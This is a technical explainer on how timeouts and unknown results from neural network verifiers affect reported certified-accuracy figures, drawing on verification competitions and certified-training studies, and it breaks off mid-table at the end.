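# How unknown and timed-out results are scored in certified accuracy figures

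## What a verifier returns and what certified accuracy counts

Certified accuracy measures how well a neural network classifier withstands small changes to its input. It is the share of test inputs for which a verifier, a program for proving properties of neural networks, has proved that no change up to a fixed size makes the network's answer wrong. Researchers use it to compare networks, training methods, and verifiers.

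Certified accuracy exists because testing can miss adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Image classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures often fail on these. An attack (a program that searches for such alterations) can show that a network is fragile at some input, but a failed search doesn't show that the network is robust there, since a better attack may still succeed. A proof rules out every attack within the stated limits. Several defences that looked successful at publication later fell to new attacks (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*).

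However, verifiers do not always return a proof or a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark that draws on six networks with 10,000 test inputs each. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per input and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 4.99%. For one network the share was 14.33%. Anyone who reports a single percentage for such a network has to decide how to count the timed-out inputs, and that choice can change the figure by a fraction of a percentage point or by most of the range from 0 to 100%.

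### Robustness at a single input

A classifier assigns a score f_j(x) to each class j on input x and picks the class with the highest score. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each input value. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give the usual definition of local robustness, under which the network is robust on x if, for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each value, the highest-scoring class is still y, the true label of x.

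For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 allows all pixels to change at once, each up or down by as much as a tenth of the full range. Tjeng and colleagues also require x′ to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The definition reduces to the sign of one number, the worst-case margin:

m(x) = the minimum of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′), over all allowed x′ and all wrong classes j.

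If m(x) is positive, the true class scores highest everywhere in the region and the network is robust on x. If m(x) is negative, the network misclassifies some allowed x′, which is a counterexample.

This definition needs no separate rule for inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The unperturbed x lies inside its own region, so if the network misclassifies x, then x is itself a counterexample and counts as falsified. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. One of the six networks in the benchmark, a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 image set, has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%, so 1,646 of its 10,000 test images count as falsified before any verifier runs.

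Some definitions of robustness don't require the network's answer to be correct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the network give the same answer throughout the region as at the centre, so a network can be robust on an input it misclassifies. Counting verified inputs under this definition measures stability rather than correctness, and the result is not comparable with certified accuracy unless misclassified inputs are dropped or counted as failures.

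### Verified, falsified, unresolved

The rules of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, define a task as a network, a property and a timeout. A tool can report that the property holds or that it is violated. The rules group timeouts, runtime errors and "unknown" answers into a third category. Tools often print "unsat" for a proof and "sat" for a counterexample, because the specification file describes what counts as a counterexample and the tool reports whether one exists.

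For certified accuracy, these answers sort the N test inputs into three groups:

- V inputs are verified: the verifier proved the network robust on them.
- F inputs are falsified: somebody found an allowed perturbation, possibly no perturbation at all, that gives a wrong answer.
- U inputs are unresolved: there is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Every input falls into exactly one group, so V + F + U = N. For the CIFAR-10 network above, Ladner and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 66.04% and 658 timeouts. If timeouts were the only unresolved results, then V = 6,604, U = 658 and F = 2,738. Subtracting the 1,646 misclassified images from F leaves 1,092 that the network classifies correctly but that have a known counterexample.

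The competition gives a tool ten points for a correct proof, ten for a correct counterexample and none for an unresolved task. This is a sensible way to grade verifiers, because finding a counterexample is as much a success for a verifier as finding a proof. Certified accuracy grades the network instead, so a counterexample counts as a failure. An unresolved input is a failure of the verifier, so it is much less obvious how it should affect the network's score.

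### Why inputs stay unresolved

Part of the reason is that the number of cases to check can grow exponentially. Most of these networks use ReLUs, units that pass a positive value through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero across the region around x, the network is linear there and a standard linear program settles the question. A ReLU whose input can fall on either side is called unstable. Each unstable ReLU splits the problem into two cases, so k of them can produce up to 2^k combinations.

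No fast general method for verification is known. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses this kind of reduction to create test cases, encoding random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that decided every such network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

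These are worst-case results, and many individual inputs are easy. Verifiers differ in how they deal with the rest.

An **incomplete verifier** replaces the network's exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it. This gives a lower bound on the margin m(x). If the bound is positive, the margin is too, and the input is verified. A negative bound can mean either that the network is fragile or that the approximation is too loose, so the verifier returns "unknown".

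*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) uses a tiny network to show how the looseness arises. The network's one input, z, lies between 0 and 1. Two hidden units compute z + 2 and −z + 2, both always positive, and the output is their sum, which is always 4. Interval arithmetic, the fastest bounding method, tracks only the range of each unit. It puts the first unit between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so it puts the output between 3 and 5, because it ignores that one unit rises as the other falls. Suppose a rival class has a constant score of 3.5. The true margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. But the computed lower bound on the margin is −0.5, and the input stays unresolved however long the program runs.

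The same thing happens with far more elaborate methods. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of one relaxation on a single image of the digit 8 and bounded how far each wrong class could outscore the right one. A proof needs all nine bounds to be negative. The looser version gave eight negative bounds, but its bound for the digit 2 was 0.0355. The tighter version lowered that bound to −0.1793 and verified the image. Maleki and colleagues call the looser result a false negative and describe the input as "verified as non-robust". In the terms used here, it is unresolved because the looser version produced no counterexample.

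A **complete verifier** would decide every input given enough time. One common design, branch and bound, starts from the same kind of approximation. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the problem, for example by treating an unstable ReLU as active in one branch and inactive in the other, and computes tighter bounds for each branch. It stops when it has proved every branch or found a counterexample in one. Other complete verifiers encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each unstable ReLU, and leave the splitting to a solver.

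A complete verifier can resolve every input only if given enough time, and every experiment sets a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it resolves only some of the inputs. A longer limit lets the complete verifier resolve more, but it doesn't help an incomplete method with a fixed approximation. The limit often depends on how much total running time is available. For a VNN-COMP benchmark built on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds per task so that the whole set fits into six hours.

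The number of inputs that hit the time limit depends heavily on the network. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a penalty on unstable ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, it averaged 101 unstable ReLUs per image, and a complete verifier with a 120-second limit left only 0.05% of the test set unresolved. The worked example below shows a very different result for one of their networks without such measures.

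Some results are unresolved for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the proof, such as a program crashing, running out of memory or encountering an unsupported operation. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, reports "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 effective input dimensions because its sampling method can't handle more. Maleki and colleagues mention a solver that often fails to converge on some inputs, although it is in theory the stronger of their two methods.

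Manino and colleagues give the fullest breakdown of inconclusive results. They ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 912 tasks made from neural network code, with 900 seconds and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. Most tasks ended without a verdict. ESBMC timed out on 539 and ran out of memory on 211. 2LS answered "unknown" on 894, judging by its logs because a built-in check stops the analysis when it detects certain mathematical functions. Across all eight tools, more than half of the inconclusive results were timeouts, but almost a third came within the first seconds, which Manino and colleagues interpret as tools rejecting tasks outright. These tools were not built for neural networks, so the proportions are weak evidence about a specialised verifier such as α,β-CROWN. But the same causes apply to such verifiers, and they matter because a longer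 time limit does not help when a tool rejects a task outright.

### From the counts to a percentage

The quantity that everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy R, the share of test inputs on which the network is in fact robust. Suppose that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never calls a non-robust input robust, and that every reported counterexample is genuine. (Wrong verdicts break the argument that follows.) Then all V verified inputs are robust and none of the F falsified inputs is. Let u be the number of unresolved inputs on which the network is robust. Nobody knows u, except that it lies between 0 and U. Since R = (V + u)/N, it follows that

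V/N ≤ R ≤ (V + U)/N.

The gap between the two ends is U/N, the unresolved share, which is zero only when the verifier settles every input. Tjeng and colleagues settled every input for one MNIST network at ε = 0.1. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a proof for all the others, so R is exactly 95.62%.

When U is above zero, there are three conventions in use.

**Counting unresolved inputs as non-robust** gives V/N, the left end of the inequality. This is the standard meaning of certified accuracy, which Kaulen and colleagues define as the fraction of inputs for which the network is provably robust. Xiao and colleagues call it "provable adversarial accuracy" and include the time limit in the definition.

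**Leaving unresolved inputs out** gives the resolved-only rate, V/(V + F). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this rate for its robustness statistics, with a limit of 45 seconds per query and timeout rates between 1% and 5% in the main results. The resolved-only rate always lies between V/N and (V + U)/N, but it can be above or below R, depending on how many of the excluded inputs are robust.

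Results are best reported as two figures, a lower one, V/N, and an upper one, (V + U)/N. The upper figure equals 1 − F/N, the share of inputs for which no counterexample has been found. Counterexamples may come from the verifier or from a separate attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the network's error in small steps and stays within ε of the original input. The upper figure is therefore an attack-based upper bound. Quoting it alone amounts to counting every unresolved input as robust.

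### One run, three figures

Xiao and colleagues report a case in which certified accuracy depends almost entirely on how unresolved images are scored. They trained a small convolutional network for MNIST adversarially, on perturbed images that an attack generates during training. They then ran the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on it at ε = 0.1. Verification was so slow that they raised the time limit from their usual 120 seconds to an hour per image and checked only the first 100 test images.

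Their full results list a provable accuracy of 19.00% and a "verifier upper bound" of 96.00%, and they explain that the gap is the inputs on which the verifier timed out. With N = 100, V is 19, F is 100 − 96 = 4, and U is 96 − 19 = 77.

The reported solve times are consistent with this, averaging 2,970 seconds per image with each timeout counted as the full 3,600 seconds. The 77 timeouts account for 277,200 of the roughly 297,000 seconds in total, so the verifier took about 14 minutes on average for each of the 23 images it resolved. The network had about 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image, roughly fifteen times as many as the MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained for stability.

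The same verifier output gives the network a score of 19% if the 77 unresolved images count as non-robust, 82.6% (19/23) if they are excluded, and 96% if they count as robust.

We cannot tell from this run which figure is closest to the truth, because R could be anywhere from 19% to 96% on these 100 images. In the same table, the network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is 95.04%. That figure cannot come from these 100 images alone, since it would then be a whole percentage, so it does not tighten the 96% bound. It makes it plausible that many of the 77 images are robust, but verification was meant to replace evidence from failed attacks.

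## Counting unresolved inputs as non-robust

Under the usual convention, V/N, the adversarially trained MNIST network scores 19%, because its 77 timeouts count against it the same way as its 4 counterexamples.

Xiao and colleagues normally allow 120 seconds per input when measuring "provable adversarial accuracy". They point out that a network can have a high R but a low provable accuracy if verification is too slow.

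Li, Xie and Li (2020) use the same ratio in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certification methods, but set the time limit in their experimental protocol rather than in the definition. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, gave each verifier 60 seconds per image and counted timeouts as "not verified". In the caption to their CIFAR-10 results, they count the same images as "non-robust". Both labels produce the same figure, but "non-robust" is a claim about the network that a timeout doesn't support.

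The 60-second limit was partly meant to limit computing time. The benchmark covered about 20 verification methods and 14 networks, and 100 images per network at 60 seconds each take just under a day per method. Li and colleagues say they count timeouts as non-robust "to favor efficient and practical verification approaches".

### The case for the convention

The main argument for counting unresolved inputs as non-robust is that, with a sound verifier, they can make V/N lower than R but never higher.

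Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) observe in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that accuracy under attack reflects the best attack available when it is measured, so a better attack may lower it later. A certified accuracy of 19%, however, remains a valid lower bound whatever attacks people invent.

Counting unresolved inputs as non-robust also prevents researchers from raising the score by stopping the verifier early. If they stop it after ten seconds, any inputs it would have verified later become unresolved, so the score falls or stays the same. If unresolved inputs counted as robust, stopping early would never lower the score and would often raise it.

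A further argument concerns users who need a proof for each answer. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that run the robustness check on every incoming input and decline to answer if the check fails. Such a system treats a timeout exactly as it treats a counterexample, because it has no proof in either case. V/N is then the share of test inputs on which the system would give a correct answer backed by a proof. (It would also give some wrong answers, because without the true label the check can only establish that an answer is stable.)

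For this user, the time limit is part of the requirement. A proof that takes an hour is useless to a system that must respond within a second, so it is reasonable to score it as a failure. But this argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to know how often an attacker could fool the network. That person needs R, and V/N may be far below it.

### Two properties in one figure

Let c be the share of truly robust inputs that the verifier manages to prove robust within the time limit. Then

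V/N = R × c.

The first factor, R, is the network's robustness, and the second, c, measures how easily the chosen verifier can prove it. Certified accuracy rises if one factor rises and the other stays the same. It can also rise while R falls, if c grows by a larger factor than R shrinks.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call robustness and certifiability "logically independent" and give an example of each without the other. Training with heavy data augmentation may produce a network that is hard to fool but whose robustness can't be proved. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but it is fragile if those distances are tiny.

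An experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows how a large change in c affects certified accuracy. They trained two small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Both had adversarial training and some simplifications that help verifiers, such as removing very small weights. The second also had the penalty on unstable ReLUs that they used for MNIST.

The penalty pushes ReLUs towards stability during training by adding a multiple of −tanh(1 + u·l) to the loss for each ReLU, where l and u are lower and upper bounds on the unit's input across the perturbation region. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, u·l is positive and the term is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, u·l is negative and the term rises towards +1 as the range widens.

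The results below are for a verifier limited to 120 seconds per image. The falsified and unresolved shares are derived from the upper and lower bounds that Xiao and colleagues report.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 50.69% | 40.45% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 31.28% | 26.78% |
| Certified accuracy, V/N | 7.09% | 20.27% |
| Falsified, F/N | 66.54% | 77.26% |
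| Unresolved, U/N | 26.37% | 2.47% |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 665.9 | 54.2 |
| Average solve time | 82.91 s | 22.33 s |

Certified accuracy nearly tripled, although the network became less accurate on unperturbed images and under attack. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish many more proofs before the time limit. The number of unresolved images fell from 2,637 to 247 in a test set of 10,000.

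The table doesn't show which network is more robust. For the network with the penalty, R lies between 20.27% and 22.74%, a narrow range because so few images are unresolved. For the other network, R could be between 7.09% and 31.28%, where the upper bound comes from the PGD attack. This second network is the more robust of the two if more than about 60% of its unresolved images are robust, and the less robust if fewer than half are.

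The drop in PGD accuracy is not decisive either. On the network with the penalty, the verifier found counterexamples for at least 404 images where PGD had found none, so PGD overstated that network's robustness by at least four percentage points, and it may have overstated the other network's by more. The rise from 7.09% to 20.27% is a real gain in proved robustness, but it is not evidence of a gain in actual robustness.

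Network size can have a similar effect. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, Xiao and colleagues trained a small and a large network with the same kind of penalty. The large one was slightly more accurate on unperturbed images, and its accuracy under PGD was 93.25%, against 92.05% for the small one. But its certified accuracy was only 59.60%, against 80.68%. The verifier left about 24% of images unresolved for the large network, where it ran on only the first 1,000, and about 1% for the small network. Most readers who saw only the certified figures would conclude that the large network was far more fragile, which the data don't support.

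The benchmark by Li and colleagues contains a sharper reversal. They trained their largest CIFAR-10 architecture, with about 200,000 neurons, in two ways. The adversarially trained version reached 41% under PGD at ε = 8/255, but no verifier certified any of the 100 images within 60 seconds. The other version was trained with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. It reached only 31% under PGD, yet the best verifier certified 28%. Li and colleagues explain in their caption that 0% means the method was too loose or too slow, so the zeros reflect the verifiers' limits at least as much as the network's robustness.

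### What "about 0%" means

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training, contains the most extreme entries of this kind. It includes two adversarial training methods for reference, PGD training and a more recent refinement called EDAC. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, the two networks classify 98.97% and 98.95% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, but the benchmark lists their certified accuracy as approximately 0.

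In the same table, a network trained with TAPS, a certified training method, has a certified accuracy of 98.52% and an accuracy under attack of 98.58%. The other two networks have very low certified accuracy, but their accuracy under attack is higher than the TAPS network's by less than half a percentage point.

A footnote gives the basis for the zeros. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first 10 test images, and it certified none of them. They probably stopped there because running all 10,000 images one after another at that limit could take up to 116 days.

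Ten images are too few to establish that the certified accuracy is zero. If they were a random sample, a network with a certified accuracy of 26% would have about a 5% chance of failing on all ten. For a network at 7.09%, like the one without the penalty in the table above, the chance would be nearly one half. "About 0%" is therefore an estimate that the verified share is small. Subtracting it from another method's certified accuracy would be misleading because it is not a count over the test set.

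The entry is even less informative about robustness. All ten images timed out, so V = 0, F = 0 and U = 10 on this sample. Counting unresolved images as non-robust gives 0%, counting them as robust gives 100%, and leaving them out gives 0/0, which is undefined. The verifier's run is compatible with the network being robust on all ten images or on none. The only substantial evidence comes from AutoAttack, which shows that R is at most 98.97% for the PGD-trained network, but not how far below that it lies.

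Mao and colleagues describe the robustness of such networks as "good but uncertifiable". "Uncertifiable" is relative to a verifier and a time limit, because a complete verifier would eventually decide every image. The evidence for "good" is that attacks failed, although AutoAttack is a demanding test.

The table lists a certified accuracy of about 0% for both adversarial training methods in all five settings of the benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, both get this score even though the EDAC network withstands AutoAttack on 42.48% of images and the PGD-trained network on 35.93%. When c is close to zero, certified accuracy is also close to zero regardless of R, so it can't be used to tell a better network from a worse one.

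Unstable neurons probably explain much of the difficulty. Mao and colleagues estimated their share by sampling 50 perturbations of an input and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, training with interval bounds left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC did. Summarising the verifiers of 2022, Li and colleagues put the practical limit of complete verification at roughly 100,000 neurons for networks trained for verification and 10,000 for others.

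### Training for verifiability

Certified accuracy is the product of R and c, so a researcher can raise it by making the network more robust or by making its robustness easier to prove. The convention credits both equally, and it can even encourage training for one particular verifier. Li and colleagues explain that each family of verifiers works best on networks with certain properties. For instance, methods based on linear approximations need those approximations to be tight, while others need the network's scores to change slowly as the input changes. A network trained to suit one method often scores poorly with another.

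That might look like teaching to the test. Several groups nevertheless defend verifiability as a goal in its own right, on somewhat different grounds.

Xiao and colleagues call their approach "co-design". Researchers usually train a network first and only then ask whether it can be verified, so they miss the chance to choose, from networks of similar quality, one that can be. Xiao and colleagues suspect that most networks have more parameters than they need, so a simpler, more verifiable network could be nearly as accurate. Their MNIST results fit this fairly well. At all three perturbation radii, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by less than half a percentage point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster. The ten-point loss on CIFAR-10 fits much less well, and they suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

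Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, say that long verification times hinder practical use in safety-critical systems. They require a network to be accurate, robust and verifiable, and argue that adversarial training typically helps with robustness but not verifiability. For each training image, their method searches for a perturbed copy that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the original, and penalises the difference. They report verification speedups of up to 450% while preserving accuracy.

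Liu and colleagues also propose measuring the three requirements separately, using attacks for robustness and the performance of existing verifiers for verifiability. This seems to me the right response to the mixing problem, because it shows whether a method has made the network more resistant to attack or made the verifier more likely to find a proof.

Kaulen and colleagues also argue that certified training should aim for networks that take little computing to verify, rather than for a few more verified inputs under ever longer time limits. Fair evaluation already takes so much computing that it may shut out groups without access to large clusters, and more people can check a network if a verifier can handle it quickly.

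Brau and colleagues go furthest and recommend networks that are certifiable by design. Suppose a network's construction guarantees that no class score changes by more than L times the largest change to any input value. If no input value changes by more than ε, the winning score can fall by at most Lε and a rival score can rise by at most Lε. If the winner leads by more than 2Lε on the unperturbed input, no allowed perturbation can change the answer. This check needs only one ordinary run of the network, so it avoids timeouts. It can still leave inputs unresolved, because a lead smaller than 2Lε shows only that this proof fails, and V/N counts those inputs as non-robust.

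The main objection to certified training is that it lowers ordinary accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of standard training, and calls such a loss often unacceptable in practice. Results from Mao and colleagues show that the loss depends heavily on the task. On CIFAR-10, standard training gives 91.27%, while the certified training method with the highest ordinary accuracy gives 54.28% at ε = 8/255 and 78.82% at ε = 2/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the loss is only about a third of a percentage point.

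Mangal and colleagues argue that if inputs from different classes are far enough apart, there exists a classifier that is accurate, robust and efficiently certifiable. However, the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that current training methods don't find such classifiers.

Better verifiers would also weaken the incentive. Li and colleagues describe an important research goal: a verifier that does not depend on special properties of the network and can therefore handle most adversarially trained networks. With such a verifier, c would be close to 1 for every network, and V/N would be close to R. They saw early progress on small networks, but the entries of about 0% in the 2025 benchmark show that verification was still far from this goal on the standard architecture for certified training.

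## How the figure moves with the verifier and the time limit

A stronger verifier or a longer time limit can raise a network's certified accuracy, V/N, even if the network stays the same. It does so by raising c, the share of truly robust inputs that the verifier proves robust.

### Certified accuracy as a function of time

For a given network and verifier, let t(x) be the time the verifier takes to prove the network robust on input x, with t(x) infinite if it never finds a proof. V(T) is the number of test inputs with t(x) ≤ T, and certified accuracy at time limit T is V(T)/N.

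Raising the time limit T can't reduce the number of verified inputs, V(T), or the number with counterexamples, F(T). The lower figure V(T)/N can therefore only rise toward the true robust accuracy R, and the upper figure 1 − F(T)/N can only fall toward it. With a complete verifier both eventually reach R, but with an incomplete one V(T)/N usually levels off below it.

All this assumes that the verifier does the same things in the same order whatever the limit, which isn't always true. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on two small MNIST networks in a configuration that spends the first 40% of the time budget on mixed-integer programming. That phase lasts 240 seconds with their 600-second limit but would last only 40 with a 100-second limit. The shorter run would therefore differ from the first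 100 seconds of the longer one, and could in principle verify an input that the longer run misses.

The amount of computing a time limit allows also depends on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues verified their networks on Nvidia H100 processors, while De Palma and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mostly used the much older Titan V and Titan XP. Papers also differ in what the limit applies to. Li and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per image. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) allows 60 seconds per verification problem, and its program checks each wrong class as a separate problem, one after another. An image with ten possible classes could therefore take nine minutes, or slightly more because the program checks the clock only between iterations.

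### Which inputs come late

Branch and bound completes a proof once the error in its lower bound is smaller than the margin m(x). Proofs therefore take longest for inputs with a margin close to zero and for inputs where the approximation is very loose. Similarly, an attack searching for a counterexample quickly finds a large region of wrong answers but can easily miss a small one.

The time needed for splitting grows quickly with depth. If a verifier splits every subproblem in two at each level, level d has 2^d subproblems, and each new level takes about as long as all the earlier ones together. Raising the time limit from 1 second to 10 then allows about three extra levels, and so does raising it from 100 seconds to 1,000. Real verifiers choose their splits more carefully, but the exponential growth explains why each further gain in V(T) tends to take more time than the last.

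On some networks, verifiers solve few additional tasks after the first few seconds. Kaulen, König and Hoos ran three verifiers on 500 tasks for a CIFAR-10 network from VNN-COMP, with a limit of 600 seconds per task. Each verifier solved between 176 and 193 tasks, but only 11 to 15 of those after the first ten seconds. α,β-CROWN left 307 tasks unsolved, which at 600 seconds each took up about 51.2 of its 51.7 hours of running time, or 99%.

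On other networks, a longer time limit lets the verifier solve more tasks. On one of the two small MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN solved 868 of 960 tasks. Assuming the other 92 ran to the limit, the solved tasks took 67 seconds on average, so a ten-second limit would have left many of them unsolved.

The perturbation radius also affects verification time. Maleki and colleagues verified MNIST networks with a fast method first, then used a slower one for whatever remained. The average time per image was higher at the middle radius, ε = 0.15, than at ε = 0.25. They explain that more images are borderline at 0.15 and need the slower method, while many at 0.25 are clearly fragile and the program stops working on them early.

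### Cutting the limit by a factor of ten

If a shorter limit lowers every network's score by about the same amount, it does little harm to a comparison. Kaulen and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They compared four certified training methods, which all rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval arithmetic described earlier:

- **IBP** training minimises a worst-case loss computed from interval bounds.
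- **CROWN-IBP** uses tighter bounds as well, mainly early in training.
- **SABR** computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example, instead of the whole perturbation region.
- **MTL-IBP** minimises a weighted sum of the loss on an adversarial example and the IBP loss.

Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, so Kaulen and colleagues looked for a set of best trade-offs instead of a single best network. A network belongs to this set, called the Pareto front, if no other network in the search beats it on one measure without losing on the other. Their automated search tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark, using fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN only on networks on the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If the front had more than five networks, they grouped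 near-duplicates and verified one from each group.

Shorter time limits lowered certified accuracy but usually changed the shape of the fronts little. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 100 seconds was enough to recover most of the networks on the 1,000-second fronts. Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, needed 250 seconds.

| Benchmark | Method | Hours at 1,000 s | Hours at the shorter limit |
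|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 1,311 | 208 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | SABR | 1,585 | 227 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 208 | 119 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | SABR | 888 | 445 |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 saving as more than tenfold, but their figures give a factor of 6.3 for MTL-IBP and 7.0 for SABR. The saving can't exceed tenfold, because cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds shortens a timed-out run by a factor of ten and doesn't change a run that finishes within 100 seconds.

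The running times also bound how much certified accuracy the extra 900 seconds can have added. Each timeout uses the whole limit T, so if the average time per input is t̄, at most a fraction t̄/T of inputs time out. The ten MTL-IBP networks took 7.5 seconds per image on average with the 100-second limit, so at most 7.5% of images were unresolved after 100 seconds. The longer limit can therefore have raised their average certified accuracy by at most 7.5 percentage points.

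The same calculation shows that the time limit can affect some training methods more than others. With a limit of 1,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verification took an average of 7.4 seconds per image for the IBP networks and 52 seconds for the SABR networks. Timeouts therefore make up at most 0.7% of images for IBP and at most 5.2% for SABR, so a longer limit could raise certified accuracy by several points for SABR but by less than one point for IBP.

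These findings support short limits for choosing among networks already trained for verification. They don't cover adversarially trained networks, which may have almost no verified inputs at either limit. Because Kaulen and colleagues used incomplete verifiers to choose the finalists, the findings also don't cover networks that perform poorly under those verifiers but well under a complete one. They warn that the 300-second limit they used to compare architectures may favour smaller models. For final published results, they recommend long limits because these give the highest certified accuracy.

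### The same network under different verifiers

Changing the verifier can affect the figure much more than changing the time limit. De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP, checked each of their networks in three ways. The weakest check used interval arithmetic alone. The second added CROWN, the incomplete method that α,β-CROWN builds on. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The third check used branch and bound. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP in the table are variants of MTL-IBP that combine the adversarial and interval parts in other ways.

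| Benchmark | Method | Interval bounds | CROWN or interval bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| | MTL-IBP | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| | Exp-IBP | 0.00% | 47.87% | 61.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CC-IBP | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| | MTL-IBP | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| | Exp-IBP | 33.88% | 33.88% | 35.04% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | CC-IBP | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
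| | MTL-IBP | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| | Exp-IBP | 0.01% | 22.96% | 26.18% |

At ε = 2/255, the certified accuracy of a single MTL-IBP network is 0%, 51% or 63%, depending on the verifier. At ε = 8/255, the figures from different verifiers differ by less than one percentage point.

The training settings explain most of this contrast. At the larger radius, the interval part of the MTL-IBP loss had a weight of 0.5, so training strongly favored networks with tight interval bounds. At the smaller radius, the weight was only 0.004. The resulting network is more accurate, but proving its robustness requires a stronger verifier.

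The order of the methods changes too. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP ranks first of the three under the two weaker checks and last under branch and bound, but the differences are a few tenths of a point, too small to support a conclusion.

A much larger reversal appears when Kaulen and colleagues retrain networks from published settings and check them with CROWN. The last column below gives published results for networks trained with the same methods but checked with complete verification. The MTL-IBP and SABR results come from the original papers, and those for IBP come from the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, who tuned IBP separately.

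| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack | Complete verification (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 63.24% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 62.84% |

Under CROWN, IBP scores highest and SABR lowest, seven points behind. Under complete verification, MTL-IBP and SABR both score about seven points higher than IBP. The last column can't be compared exactly with the others because the published networks are not the retrained ones. But the attack results show that retraining doesn't explain the reversal. Attacks defeat the IBP network on 42.5% of images, so no sound verifier could certify it above 57.50%, which is well below the published figures for MTL-IBP and SABR.

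So a paper that used only CROWN could conclude that the newer methods had made certified accuracy worse. *Certified Training* (Müller et al., 2022), which introduced SABR, uses a more precise verifier, MN-BaB. It tracks possible values with polyhedra, which capture linear layers exactly, whereas interval arithmetic uses only boxes.

Kaulen and colleagues measured how well CROWN, an incomplete verifier, ranks networks from one training method. For each front, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between certified accuracy under CROWN and under complete verification. The correlation is 1 when both put the networks in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

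| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
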